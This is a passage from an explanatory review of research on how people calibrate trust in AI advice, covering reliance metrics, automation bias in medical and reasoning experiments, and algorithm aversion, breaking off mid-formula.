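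METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can score them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. These ratios are rough because the comparison mixes different tasks and methods.

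A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned to recognise the tasks on which it always succeeds could depend on it for those, while one who knew only the average would have to check every result to use it safely.

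### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways to compare trust with capability. Calibration is how closely trust matches capability, specificity is how much trust varies with the part of the system and the conditions, and resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If X-ray software is right 95% of the time on adults and 60% on children, but doctors trust it almost equally for both, their trust has poor resolution.

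Calibration is easiest to check if users state their trust as a probability. Suppose a user gives each of 100 answers from an AI system an 85% chance of being right, and 85 turn out to be right. The user is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which 15 answers are wrong. Another user might give every right answer a 60% chance and every wrong answer a 40% chance. That user is poorly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, because the estimates separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Someone deciding whether to accept a particular answer needs discrimination, which calibration on average does not provide.

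In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared LLMs' confidence in their answers with people's estimates of how likely those answers were to be right. Researchers can treat the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers as its confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets of estimates, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models' probabilities contained information about likely mistakes that users did not get from the text. Comparing these estimates does not replace checking the answers, because a model can be confidently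 wrong.

Most studies measure trust with questionnaires rather than by asking for probabilities. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI this way, asking how far people agree with statements such as "the system is dependable". The answers can show that trust rose or fell, or that one group trusts a system more than another. To show that trust is too high or too low, researchers also need to vary the system's reliability and check whether the answers change with it.

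People's stated trust also only partly predicts their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425). Their statements accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about a system brought users' confidence closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

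### Good advice followed and bad advice resisted

Reliance is easier than trust to compare with reliability, because researchers can count how often people follow right and wrong advice. But a simple count can include cases where the advice had no influence. If a doctor and the software both diagnose pneumonia, the doctor's final diagnosis will match the software's whether or not the doctor paid attention to it.

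Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this by asking people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They ignore the cases in which the person and the AI agreed at first, and calculate two rates from the rest:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
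- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always followed good advice and always resisted bad advice would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues tested these measures on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it. The explanations raised relative AI reliance from about 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Average trust on a 7-point scale hardly differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40), so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

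The researchers conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that alone would also have significantly lowered self-reliance. This inference is weak, because a study of this size could easily miss a real fall in self-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) interprets a similar result more cautiously. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but a direct test found no evidence that they affected people's responses to right and wrong advice differently. The paper therefore warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clear trade-off, in which explanations that included examples were associated with more switching to good advice but less resistance to bad advice.

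### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI system each answer the same 100 questions. The person then sees the AI's answers and can change their own. Their first answers match on 65 questions, and the person keeps all 65 of those answers.

| First answers | Cases | Person follows the AI | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | No disagreement | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 20 | 20 |
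| Only the person right | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 5 | No disagreement | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 28 of 35 disagreements | 82 |

The person alone would have got 70 right, and the AI alone 85. With the AI's help, the person gets 82 right, which is 12 more than without it but 3 fewer than by always following the AI. If the person could tell who was right in every disagreement, the score would be 95. This is the highest score possible from choosing between the two answers, because both are wrong in the other 5 cases.

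The person both over-relies and under-relies on the AI, making 8 mistakes by following wrong advice and 5 by rejecting right advice. Over-reliance raises the rate at which they follow the AI and under-reliance lowers it, so their overall reliance looks well calibrated. They follow the AI in 80% of disagreements, and it is right in 71% of them (25 of 35). Schemmer and colleagues' measures separate the two problems. Relative AI reliance is 80% (20 of 25), but relative self-reliance is only 20% (2 of 10).

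The person shows no ability to tell when the AI is right, because they follow it equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. Someone who followed it in a random 80% of disagreements would also get 82 right on average.

Bringing the follow rate closer to the AI's success rate would not help. Someone who followed the AI in a random 71% of disagreements would expect to get only about 81 right. A person who knows only that the AI is right in 71% of disagreements should follow it every time. A calibrated belief that the AI is right 71% of the time is therefore different from a policy of following it 71% of the time.

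### Separating the follow rate from discrimination

Guo and colleagues use decision theory to work out how much each kind of mistake costs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In the worked example it is 80%. They then compare four scores:

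| Score | Meaning | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow whichever of the two is better on average | 85 |
| Benchmark | Make the best possible use of the information in each case | 95 |
| Benchmark at the person's reliance level | Follow the AI as often as the person does, but in the best-chosen cases | 92 |
| Actual score | What the person achieves | 82 |

The person would get 92 right by following the AI in 28 disagreements, all 25 in which it is right and 3 in which it is wrong, and keeping their own right answer in the other 7. The reliance loss is the 3 right answers (95 minus 92) lost by following the AI too often. The discrimination loss is the 10 right answers (92 minus 82) lost by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is 10 here, to make experiments comparable.

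The two kinds of loss call for different remedies. In an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than the benchmark, but that this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases, so telling people to trust it less would have improved their scores very little.

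Whether someone over-relies or under-relies also depends on what they could have known. The benchmark of 95 applies only if something in each case shows whether the person or the AI is right. The ideal reliance level in the worked example is then 71%, and the person over-relies. If nothing distinguishes the disagreements from one another, the best policy is to follow the AI every time, so the ideal level is 100% and the same person under-relies.

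The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the person feels sure of their own answer in 12 of the 35 disagreements, and is right in 8 of those 12 but in only 2 of the other 23. If they keep their own answer when they feel sure and follow the AI otherwise, they will get 89 right. Whether the AI's errors follow a pattern matters here because, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, people can learn to spot systematic errors but not random ones.

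Researchers therefore have to estimate how informative the cases were, and Guo and colleagues offer an upper and a lower estimate. The upper estimate treats every case as unique, which effectively assumes that an ideal decision-maker knows each outcome, as the 95 does. The lower estimate is based on what could be learned from groups of similar cases. They relied mainly on the upper estimate but report that the lower one supported their conclusions.

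The framework can also account for some errors being worse than others, although the worked example counts every mistake equally. If the person's own mistakes were false alarms and the AI's were missed cases of pneumonia, 82 right answers could be better for patients than the 85 the person would get by always following the AI.

### Decisions without a known right answer

All of these measures require researchers to know which answers were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers cannot know this for many real decisions. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. Benk and Sokol argue that we learn little about the hiker's decision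 from knowing that the tool deserved trust. The hiker might have done better to turn back, wait for the fog to clear or ask someone with more experience.

Benk and Sokol distinguish between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, and the probabilities are at least knowable. In a large-world problem, some of these are unknowable, and people may not be sure what they want. They argue that trust calibration suits only small-world problems, for three reasons. Calibration requires a way to tell whether the AI's output is correct. It also requires a stable standard, but a conversation with an AI system may change what the user wants. Finally, it takes the decision as given, leaving the user only to accept or reject a recommendation. They see Guo and colleagues' framework as an example of this limitation, since it assumes known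 payoffs and an optimal choice.

The hiker's story supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. The tool was right about distance, and nothing suggests that it had assessed safety. In Jacovi and colleagues' account, trust always concerns a particular expectation of a system, so a hiker could have warranted trust in the tool's distances and unwarranted trust in it as a guide to safety. Calibration can describe that mistake, but the objection is right that it gives the hiker no reason to care more about shelter than about speed. The injury is weak evidence either way, because a good decision can turn out badly. Measures of reliance reduce the role of luck by counting many cases, but this works only when similar decisions recur.

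Benk and Sokol also argue that researchers often turn open problems into closed ones so that they can study them. Bean and colleagues' experiment partly fits this description. Doctors set the right answers, revising each scenario until they all agreed on what the patient should do. This left out cases on which competent doctors would disagree, although patients with such symptoms also ask chatbots for advice. But the errors in the experiment were still real. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

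That example also shows that some failures can be detected without a right answer, since two opposite recommendations for the same symptoms cannot both be good. The same test could apply to advice on personal and moral questions, which may have no single correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people choose between AI advisors on such questions when the advisors' recommendations and reasons match the person's values to different degrees. This can show which advisor people prefer and why, but not whether they are right to follow it.

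Trust is hardest to calibrate when the AI changes the standard for judging its advice. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to have a knee operation and comes away caring less about walking long distances and more about avoiding pain. The patient's later satisfaction with the decision would not show whether the chatbot helped them understand what they wanted or persuaded them to want something else. Benk and Sokol would assess how the decision was made, including whether the person's goals and alternatives were properly considered. They do not yet offer a way to measure this, and they concede that decisions are difficult to judge without looking at their outcomes.

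They claim only that researchers use calibration beyond its proper scope, not that trust is irrelevant. Many decisions involve some questions whose answers can be checked and others whose answers can't. Doctors can eventually find out whether a frail patient had pneumonia, so a hospital can measure whether they rely on the X-ray software too much or too little. But whether that patient should have had aggressive treatment may depend on what the patient valued, which can't be settled by counting right and wrong answers.

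## When do people rely on AI more than it deserves?

People who get advice from a computer may stop checking whether it is right. Psychologists call this automation bias. It causes errors of commission, such as treating a healthy patient because X-ray software wrongly flagged pneumonia, and errors of omission, such as overlooking pneumonia because the software didn't flag it. Experiments have produced both kinds of error in specialists as well as in the general public. They provide less clear evidence of how often people make these errors with systems that are usually right.

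The idea that people rely too much on automated aids comes from research on aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, people who had it were more likely to miss the event than people who didn't. *Black Box Warning*, an article on the use of language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' view that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think carefully about what they have.

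In a 2012 review of studies of computer advice in medicine, Kate Goddard and colleagues proposed measuring automation bias by counting how often clinicians switch from a right answer to the computer's wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, put the rates in earlier studies at 6% to 11%. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates. The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but a wrong AI estimate replaced a correct one about 7% of the time. A rate like this may be low because people received little wrong advice, even if they often followed it. To find out how people respond to wrong advice, researchers usually plant errors.

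### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

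Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% and 24.8% correctly, and very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%. Even the most experienced group therefore misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. These figures do not include how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions raising accuracy rather than wrong ones lowering it.

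An eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review tested errors of omission, in which readers miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, but the drop is large. Errors of omission may be harder to prevent than errors of commission, in which readers accept a wrong flag, because nothing prompts readers to check what the AI failed to flag.

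Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

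Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the quality of the reasoning. Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not harm diagnoses in the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large. The trial shows that trained physicians can be misled. Because it had no untrained or unaided group, it does not show whether the course helped them or whether they would have done better without ChatGPT.

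Wrong advice may mislead people about as much when it comes from a person as when it comes from a machine. In *Do as AI say* (2021), researchers gave physicians accurate or inaccurate diagnostic advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and physicians from other specialties did about 38% better. The stated source of the advice made no significant difference. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice when the right answer is uncertain.

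A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion may have made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied mistakes an AI system made itself, rather than errors planted by researchers. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, using cases that were deliberately hard to diagnose. An AI assistant followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions only in some consultations, chosen at random.

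When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Evidently, many cases that misled the AI also misled doctors working without it. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance, though a larger study might have confirmed it. Access to the assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was right from 62.3% to 74.6%. That benefit may not carry over to ordinary practice, because the unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up. The assistant's maker is also among the paper's listed affiliations.

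### Reasoning problems with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared the effects of right advice, wrong advice and no advice. Their three main experiments and a small additional online sample had 1,372 participants in total. Each participant answered seven questions for which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

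Participants with access to a chatbot, GPT-4o, could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the intuitive wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. The questions it got wrong varied at random.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some people would have given the intuitive wrong answer anyway. The effect on accuracy is a better guide:

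| Condition in the first experiment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Wrong advice from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, although people did not ask it for advice on nearly half of the questions. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

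Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a tool such as a calculator for one part of a task while still thinking about the rest. Their results show that people often gave the chatbot's answer, but not how much they thought about it first. Someone who read the wrong explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the data as someone who copied the answer without reading further. People who said they trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often. People who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence followed them less often, which fits the idea that scrutiny helps.

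### Fewer "I don't know" answers

AI advice can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise leave unanswered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to get wrong, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

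In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect also occurred when people saw the model's answer automatically, without asking for it. They declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people without AI.

When people weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Some people with AI must have accepted the model's wrong answer over a right one they already had or could have reached. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people's average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

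The stronger evidence comes from participants who earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, because guessing instead of saying "I don't know" is not in itself a mistake when wrong answers carry no penalty. In an experiment that reminded participants of these payments before every question, people without AI declined to answer 41% of the questions and got 27% right, which works out to an average loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. People with AI declined only 8% and got 16% right, for an average loss of about 36 cents.

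The payments did make people more careful. In the same experiment, participants who could earn or lose money consulted the model on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 for those who could not, and they got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payments would do less to encourage "I don't know" answers when AI was available. None of the three experiments that tested this supported it.

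The researchers deliberately chose nearly useless advice to rule out sensible delegation to a reliable system. Participants may still have assumed that the model was about as reliable as chatbots they had used before. More advanced models, including GPT-5.5, often answered the film questions correctly, except the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers become as rare when the advice is usually right. If they did, that would often be an improvement, because people would be giving correct answers where they would otherwise have had none.

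### Why people follow wrong advice

One explanation is that following advice saves effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to say whether the figure was right. Half also had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

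This extra step made people reject fewer figures. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68% with the step and 66% without it). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes more effort. That is accurate, but the effect was small.

Reliance on AI seems to depend more on how hard errors are to detect than on how much effort they take to correct. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of simple slips such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that could not be recognised without understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Many probably wanted to find the errors but did not know how. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) similarly reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder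 to verify. The evidence on whether time pressure has the same effect is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists relied on the AI more when they had to hurry, and their automation-bias errors became larger but no more frequent. Shaw and Nave gave some participants a 30-second limit and found no reliable sign that it changed how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

Another explanation is that chatbots write fluently and sound confident. The best evidence is Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues think a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond, but they did not test this by varying the wording. Sánchez also considers the danger of confident language plausible but untested in the medical studies he reviewed. Fluency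 cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in Dratsch's study followed the AI when it gave only a rating on a scale.

Early success may also make people trust a system too much. Dratsch and colleagues assumed this when they made the first ten suggestions correct, but their experiment cannot confirm it because no group saw early mistakes. Beck and colleagues tested it by making the first three figures all right for half of their participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. However, they cite a 2021 study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that early interactions strongly shape later behaviour. First impressions may matter more when people use a system for weeks than when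 they check ten tables, or when they get feedback that the early answers were right, but these experiments do not settle either possibility.

People may also expect AI to fail only where a human would. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a hard mathematical problem may assume that it can count the letters in a word, because any person who could do the first could do the second. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's answer on one question to its likely performance on another. They found that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, especially when mistakes have serious consequences, because people misjudge which questions the models will get wrong.

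A later experiment gives less support to the idea that human-like expectations drive reliance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, because such failures are more surprising and would leave people less certain of how well the tool performs. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

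The same bids suggest that people respond weakly to error rates in general. To someone who cares only about the average payoff, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth up to 25 cents. Participants bid 27 cents after seeing one failure and 21 cents after seeing five. The comparison is rough, because they had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted they could do it well. But if people adjust their reliance too little for error rates, they will tend to under-use good systems and over-use bad ones.

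General attitudes to AI are another possible cause. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who had expressed more favourable views of AI a week earlier let more errors through and were less accurate. Shaw and Nave found a similar link between trust in AI and following wrong answers. Neither study could assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. Beck and colleagues' design also gave an advantage to people inclined to reject figures, because four of the seven figures on which the researchers judged accuracy were wrong. With a system that was wrong one time in twenty, the same inclination could have made people less accurate.

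### Do the experiments exaggerate the problem?

The planted error rates are far higher than those of a good system.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Unaided comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch's radiologists | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | No |
| AI-trained physicians | 50% in the group with planted errors | No |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About 50% | Yes |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly 100% | Yes |
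| Beck and colleagues | 40% or 70%, depending on the group | No |

Studying how people respond to wrong advice is easier with a system that errs often, because it provides more cases. But such studies cannot measure how much harm over-reliance does in practice, which also depends on how often the system in use errs. A doctor who accepts four out of five wrong suggestions will seldom be misled by a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases. Some systems in use are much less accurate than that. Sánchez describes a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

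Following an adviser that is usually right can also be sensible, even though it means accepting some wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it answered about 51% of questions correctly on average, compared with 46% for people without it. If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's error rate, access would improve average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time.

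Partial reliance can be reasonable too. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the pathologists' final answers nearly as much as their own first estimate did. They count this as a bias, but also note that moving halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. Pathologists would be over-relying on the AI if they gave its wrong estimates as much weight as its right ones when there was a way to tell them apart.

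The case for deference becomes stronger as AI improves. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans, it also outperforms humans working with AI. In such cases, a doctor who checks every answer and sometimes overrules the system may do more harm than one who follows it. This argument is about average accuracy, so it does not help a patient whose doctor follows a wrong answer that would have been easy to catch.

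A large trial of breast screening shows that a good system can benefit patients even if the people using it are prone to automation bias. The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez summarises, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. If radiologists had overlooked many cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and it tested only one AI system in one country.

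Incentives and feedback also reduce over-reliance, at least when people receive both. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without incentives or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

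But wrong advice still lowered these participants' accuracy. With incentives and feedback, they got 45.5% of the questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they answered without a chatbot. Without incentives and feedback, the figures were 30.7% and 42.4%. The gap was 19 percentage points with incentives and feedback and 12 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Incentives and feedback improved people's reasoning generally, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm done by a wrong answer from the chatbot. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants, without feedback, and it had no meaningful effect. Changes to the interface may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about the likely accuracy of recommendations raised physicians' scores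 by 7.6 percentage points.

Experts may be less prone to automation bias when they do their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Such participants may accept a suggestion just to finish quickly. Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias even though rating mammograms was close to their normal work, but they knew that no patient would suffer from their mistakes.

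The most direct evidence from ordinary clinical work comes from two hospitals in western China. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to go straight to the consultation. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and medical history, then wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations were 29% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own.

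Tao and colleagues then looked for signs that specialists were copying the reports. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on those who had not. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in any of five areas, including diagnosis and treatment. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence against direct copying.

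The result is reassuring about large changes in how doctors work, but less informative about whether they follow wrong advice. If a chatbot is usually right, doctors who copy every diagnosis will write much the same notes as doctors who copy none. The chatbot's diagnoses substantially agreed with the specialists' in 67% of cases, and in most of the others the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. A better test would take only the reports with a wrong diagnosis and compare how often specialists who read them made that diagnosis with how often specialists made it for similar patients without a report. The specialists seem to have used the suggestions. Of the 72 who called the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

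People also act on wrong output outside experiments, as cases from courtrooms and roads show. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots. The study concerned older software for reading electrocardiograms, so the rate may not apply to current AI.

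Relying on a good AI system may also weaken people's own skills too slowly for short experiments to detect. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. If the AI did cause it, doctors who rely on such a system may gradually lose the skill they need to notice what it misses.

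## When do people rely on AI less than it deserves?

People also reject algorithmic advice that is better than the alternative, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and the algorithm may be anything from a simple formula to a large language model. Some experiments have instead found algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight when they think it comes from a computer. These people can still rely on algorithms too little, because they may follow an algorithm more than they would follow a person but less than its accuracy warrants.

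### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

Statistical formulas outperformed experts long before modern AI. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, in which algorithms did 10% better than people on average. The paper investigates why people often choose the human forecaster anyway.

In their first study, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how real students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before the main task, some participants saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's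 would determine their pay for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank earned $1.

Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's predictions and $1.38 by using their own. But people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. The same thing happened when participants chose between the model and another person, and when the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

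Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to how people react to mistakes. A driver who chooses a slow route will probably shrug it off, but may stop using a satnav that makes the same mistake. Seeing the model's predictions lowered people's confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's predictions, which were worse, lowered confidence in the human in only one. People who had seen the model's predictions were still about as confident in it as in the human, yet most chose the human.

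These participants had some reason to be disappointed in the model, since average earnings of $1.78 mean that it came within five percentiles for only about 18% of students. But their own predictions came that close for about 14%, so the model's errors didn't justify relying on their own judgment instead. This is a clear case of under-reliance, because only money was at stake and many participants had seen the evidence. It cost them only about 40 cents each.

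A little control may be enough to overcome people's reluctance to use algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### Preferring an algorithm to a person

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied people who had not seen the algorithm perform. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers calculated the weight each person gave to the advice:

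weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

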